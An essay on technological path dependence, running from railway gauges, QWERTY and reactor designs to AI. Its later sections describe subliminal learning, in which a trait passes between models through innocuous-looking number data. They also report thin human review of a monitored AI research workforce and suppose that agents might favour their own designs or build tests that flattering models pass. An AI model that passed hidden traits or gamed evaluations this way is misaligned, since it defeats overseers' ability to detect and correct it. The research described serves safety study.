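Most of makers' decisions about a product disappear with the product, but a few early ones last for centuries. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson, who built one of the first modern railways, had worked with coal carts of that gauge near Newcastle. Later railways copied him so that their trains could run on neighbouring lines, although most engineers would have preferred a wider track. The economic historian Douglas Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that Stephenson's rivals for the line from Liverpool to Manchester had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won the contract, much of the world might now use their gauge.

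Anyone who wants to steer a technology over decades needs influence as lasting as Stephenson's. They also need to understand how they are using it, whereas Stephenson was just continuing with what he knew.

### What one extra ball can do

In a process the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw, much as each railway that used Stephenson's gauge gave neighbouring railways a reason to adopt it.

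If r of the n balls are red, the chance of drawing red is r/n, so the expected share of red balls after the draw is

(r + r/n)/(n + 1) = r/n.

At any point, a colour's expected final share equals its current share. One extra red ball at the start, making it 2 to 1, raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 50 of each colour, an extra red ball raises it only from 50% to 50.5%, about 1/34 of the early ball's effect.

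But an early ball does not guarantee the outcome, since blue still ends up with the majority in a quarter of the urns that start with two red balls and one blue. Makers have the most influence over the average outcome when they act early, but that is also when they are least able to predict what will actually happen, which makes Collingridge's dilemma worse.

One technology often takes nearly the whole market, whereas in Pólya's urn both colours usually keep a share. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody has a preferred side of the road. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road and made a few drivers swerve, everyone else joins it. An observer who knew exactly what drivers wanted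 could not have predicted which side would win.

In Puffert's example, two technologies, A and B, become more useful as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A. They get 10 + 0.1a from A and 8 + 0.1b from B, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The other half naturally prefer B, and get 8 + 0.1a from A and 10 + 0.1b from B. People choose the technology they naturally prefer until one leads by more than 20 adopters. After that, even people who naturally prefer the other are better off joining the majority, and the market is locked in.

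Suppose technologies A and B are competing, and A's maker recruits ten extra adopters at the start. If later adopters arrive in random order, this raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 75%. Recruiting the same ten people has no effect once B is 60 adopters ahead. By then, even someone who prefers A gets a payoff 4 units higher from B, so a government that wanted to revive A would have to pay each new adopter more than that difference. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in.

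### Whether people with foresight can avoid a bad outcome

Arthur also argued that a market can lock in the worse technology. In another of his examples, everyone gets a payoff of 10 + 0.1a from choosing A or 4 + 0.3b from choosing B, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen each. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4. That makes A slightly better for the next person, who also chooses it, and nobody ever tries B. After 100 people have chosen, their payoffs add up to 1,495. If they had all chosen B, the total would have been 1,885.

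The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that somebody would notice the potential gain from B. A company that owned B could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. On Arthur's numbers, the company would have to give the first 20 customers discounts worth about 63 in total, after which B would attract people without help. The gain to be shared would be 390. They concluded that markets rarely stay with an inferior technology when switching would be worth the cost.

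A company can steer the outcome with a small, well-timed payment only if it owns the better technology and knows how good it will become. Puffert objects that in the historical cases people usually didn't know. Railway builders could not foresee which local lines would join up, so by the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use. Railway companies there soon agreed on one, but Spain kept its own gauge, which would cost an estimated $5 billion to convert.

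### How a submarine reactor came to power cities

A nuclear reactor needs something to carry heat away, and most designs also need something to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

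Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light water reactors largely to their head start. The American navy had chosen the design for submarines, where a reactor has to be compact, and had paid to develop it. In the 1950s the American government wanted to show quickly that nuclear energy had peaceful uses, and adapting the navy's design was faster than finding the best one for a power station. Engineers then learned from each plant how to build the next, so light water became the sensible choice for new customers, even if another design might have been better had it received as much development. More than 80% of the world's power reactors now use light water.

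The claim that another design might have been better is the weak point, since nobody developed the alternatives as much as light water. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors for decades, and one of them, Dungeness B, took nearly twenty years to start generating electricity. The delay may reflect a poor design, or the lack of experience that Cowan's argument predicts. But the case for path dependence requires only that a different early choice could have led to a different lasting result, even if light water wasn't inferior.

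Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the US Navy's reactor programme, chose the light-water reactor because he wanted one that would fit in a submarine. American submarines still use light-water reactors seventy years later, so his choice has lasted in the navy as he intended. It has also shaped nuclear power stations for almost as long, although they have different needs and he did not choose the reactor with them in mind.

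### The keyboard dispute

QWERTY, the arrangement of letters on most English keyboards, dates from the 1870s. Its designers chose it partly to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won because schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people who knew how to use them, which gave more people a reason to learn it. David thought this kept out better arrangements, including one that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s.

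Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the most impressive evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from dubious experiments. They cited other studies that put its advantage at 2–6%, and they argued that retraining typists would never recoup its cost. Donald Norman, an expert on the design of everyday objects, estimates the advantage at about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours, someone who types for two hours every working day would need about four years to regain that time with a 5% saving, which is six minutes a day. With a 10% saving, they would need about two years. Either way, the loss from staying with QWERTY is modest, and Liebowitz and Margolis were right that it is not a major market failure.

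They were less successful against David's main point. As Puffert observes, they suggested that manufacturers could have taught customers to type on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any manufacturers did while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Historical events probably did determine which keyboard became standard, and this probably did little harm. Hundreds of millions of people still use an arrangement designed partly to solve a problem that disappeared over a century ago.

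### Choices that lasted as intended

These cases come from a debate about historical accidents, so they may make deliberate long-run steering look rarer than it is. The French revolutionaries are a better test, because they openly tried to make choices for all time. In the 1790s they introduced the metric system, a ten-hour day and a calendar with ten-day weeks. France made decimal time compulsory for only a few months, and Napoleon abolished the calendar after about twelve years, but the metric system spread to almost every country.

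The same people had much the same intentions for all three reforms, so intention doesn't explain the difference in their outcomes. Competition from existing standards explains more of it. French weights and measures had varied from town to town, so merchants gained a lot from a common system. But all of Europe already shared the 24-hour day and the seven-day week, which made them much harder to displace. Even the metric system needed later support. In 1812 Napoleon let shopkeepers return to units resembling the old ones, and France made metric units compulsory again only in 1840.

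In a commercial example, the effect of early choices lasted for less time. In the 1970s the Japanese company JVC wanted its VHS video recorders to beat Sony's Betamax. It shared VHS with several large competitors and chose a longer playing time, while Sony's first cassettes were too short for an American football game. Shops and manufacturers increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. JVC got the result it wanted, and it lasted about twenty years, until discs replaced tapes. VHS succeeded because of deliberate choices as well as increasing returns, although JVC could not have known how much fitting a football game on a tape would matter.

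Laws can also preserve an early choice. British coal mines owned many of the small railway wagons they shipped coal in, and nineteenth-century rules protected the mines against unfair treatment by the railways. By the early twentieth century the wagons were badly outdated. The historian Peter Scott calculated that larger, railway-owned wagons could have cut operating costs by about 56%, though another historian has defended the small ones as convenient for customers. The old rules made it expensive for the railways to get rid of the small wagons, and the savings would come only after most of them had gone. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. So lock-in can end quickly when someone changes the rules that support it.

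### Momentum

The idea of technological momentum, which Dafoe counts among the forms of determinism, comes from the historian Thomas Hughes. He studied large systems such as electricity networks, which include engineers, companies, university courses and laws as well as machines. These systems become harder to change as they grow because more people have skills, money and careers that depend on them.

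In a 1969 article, Hughes traced this process in the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia for fertiliser by combining gases at very high pressure. The war created huge demand for ammonia, which is also a raw material for explosives. When demand fell, BASF had more expert staff and expensive equipment than it needed, so it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. World oil prices collapsed around 1930, leaving the petrol far too expensive to sell without help. In December 1933 IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, agreed to expand production in return for a price guarantee from the new Nazi government.

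Nobody at BASF in 1910 intended to supply a dictator with fuel. Each step gave the existing engineers and equipment work to do and made the next step easier to justify. In Arthur's model, a technology persists because new users follow earlier ones. Momentum doesn't require such followers, because an organisation can look for new purposes to keep itself busy. Hughes thought large shocks could break momentum. On his account, makers will lose influence as their technology succeeds, even if they still run the company.

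### Traits that pass through numbers

Early choices in AI may also last because models produce much of the material that trains other models. The goblin habit that passed between OpenAI's models appeared in words that staff could search for. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

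Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. In one of Nief and colleagues' trials, which used wolves, the share of answers that mentioned the animal rose from about 9% to 50%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a person or an AI judge reading such data would find at most a slight trace of the trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that also process images, and it became stronger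 as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

In the original experiments the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why this should help. Suppose both start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. If G describes how small changes in the weights alter the answers to the number task, the teacher's answers differ from the student's by about GΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηGᵀGΔ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

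Δᵀ(ηGᵀGΔ) = η|GΔ|².

The result is a square, so it cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any task therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and the student may pick up the trait as well. If the two models started with different weights, the same change could have a different effect in the student, and the argument fails.

Later work has weakened the condition without removing it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small student models and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students acquired a stronger preference than any of the controls. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, 19% did. Among the students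 that did, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points in the first case and by less than one in the second.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of using the cheaper and more common method of training a small add-on. It also usually disappeared when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after retraining all the weights, but in a much smaller model. They also found that part of the signal could be simply how often each number appeared. Random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's lists passed on 40–92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another.

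A company that builds a new base model from fresh starting weights therefore probably interrupts much of this kind of inheritance, but one that repeatedly fine-tunes versions of the same base model has more reason to worry. A trait has to survive many steps to affect the long run, and these experiments test only one. If each model passes on 90% of a trait's strength, about 12% is left after 20 models, compared with 82% if each passes on 99%. Nobody knows which rate is closer for the traits that matter, or whether some traits grow stronger with each step.

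### When AI does much of the research

People have so far decided which habits of one model to keep in the next. Figures Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest how far this work is moving to AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its research and development tasks on a scale from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where it works without any person. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

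Anthropic calls the index a prototype and acknowledges that its own models did the rating. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. No area in the index had reached level 5. A model that leads a task doesn't necessarily choose it, so the figures are a better measure of who does the work than of who sets its direction.

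Supervision has nevertheless become thin for the amount of work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. A person who reviews one flagged record in 2,000 can catch an obvious failure, but would probably not notice agents slightly favouring designs like their own.

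If AI systems take over more of the research, early choices could last longer even without hidden signals. Human newcomers question what earlier researchers took for granted, but thousands of copies of one model may all share the same assumptions. This would preserve good choices as well as bad ones. For example, if a developer had given a model a sincere concern for honesty, it might build honest successors, but if the developer had accidentally taught it to please its examiners, it might design tests that models with the same tendency would pass.

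Faster research would also shorten the period in which makers can easily steer a technology. If AI compressed ten years of development into one, they would have to recognise and correct a bad early choice within months. The same agents could help them look for it, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did with known faults, but someone would first have to suspect the fault.

### Whether a choice could last for millions of years

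Some philosophers are concerned with effects that last far longer. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that an enormous number of people could live in the future and that their lives matter as much as ours. They conclude that in many situations, what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. One obvious objection to this view, called strong longtermism, is that nobody can have such an effect on purpose.

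The effects of most actions fade. *Visualizations of the significance* gives the example of Oslo paying for either flu vaccines or snow sculptures one winter. The vaccines would do more good, but by the following year the city would probably be much the same either way. A choice can matter over a million years only if something stops the world from returning to the course it would otherwise have taken.

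William MacAskill thinks AI could make early choices last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to allow effects that never fade. Past rulers lost control because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or new technologies and rivals appeared. A government whose officials were AI systems might avoid the problem of succession, since it could copy them exactly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a similar argument in 2022, pointing out that computers can compare copies and repair errors. If a government keeps five copies of its founding instructions, and each has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that most of them are damaged at the same check is about one in 100,000.

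In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill also suggests that whoever settles a star system first could keep it indefinitely, if defending one is much easier than conquering one. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would bring these possibilities much closer, and he puts the chance that one will begin within ten years at more than one in three.

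Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long expected competition to shape the far future more than anyone's present ideals. In a 2009 essay he described our time as a rare period of wealth in which people can keep beliefs and habits that do not help them survive or multiply. He expected our descendants to lose that freedom as populations grew to match resources. More recently he has written about cultural drift. When many small cultures compete, those with harmful customs tend to disappear. Hanson argues that the world now has fewer and larger cultures, which change quickly and face much weaker selection, so their values can drift in directions nobody chose. He expects groups with more children and stricter boundaries to replace them eventually.

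Competition and drift would both undo makers' choices, but they threaten different ones. Competition removes choices that put people who keep them at a disadvantage, such as making AI systems honest when flattery earns more. It has no such effect on which side of the road people drive on. Drift can change customs that are easy to keep, but it does not easily change a standard on which everyone has to agree, because a driver who switches sides alone will crash. The choices most likely to last are therefore those that are easy to keep and hard to abandon alone, like a railway gauge. Most of the values that makers hope to pass on have neither property.

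MacAskill can accept all this and answer that a sufficiently powerful regime could suppress both competition and drift. To last indefinitely, though, the regime would need its risk of collapse to keep falling. With a constant 1% risk each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every century, because the regime uses its power to make itself more secure, the chance that it never collapses is about 13%. MacAskill calls a related idea "lock-in escape velocity", the point at which a regime's control secures further control faster than threats can end it.

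Defenders of persistence therefore have to show that the risk of collapse would keep falling quickly. They can point to technical means such as exact copying. They have less evidence that a regime could foresee every threat, including disputes among its own AI officials over how the founding instructions apply in circumstances the founders did not imagine. They also have to show contingency, meaning that a different choice by the makers would have led to a different kind of regime. If any powerful AI would lead to the same kind, no particular maker's choice would explain it, even if the regime lasted a million years.

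Those who expect the effects of early choices to fade have to show that some source of change would survive every attempt to stop it. Hanson has suggested that a world government might rot from within, as old companies and old software do. That is plausible, but all known examples of such decay involve organisations of mortal people or programs that people maintained. A commenter on MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that one culture could not hold together across several star systems because messages between them would take too long. Even with the nearest star, an exchange of messages would take more than eight years. MacAskill's argument about defence still partly holds, since settlers could keep their star system even if they no longer resembled the people who sent them, but the founders would then have determined only who owned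 the future and not what it was like.

Researchers could test some of this on a small scale now by training a long chain of AI models, each on material from the one before, and measuring whether a trait chosen at the start survives. They could then repeat the measurement after making the models compete for users. The results could not settle what happens over a million years, but a chain of twenty models would roughly match a decade of releases from one company. Researchers should also track traits that nobody chose, because a perfect copy of a model's weights preserves everything in them, including any faults the developer has not found.
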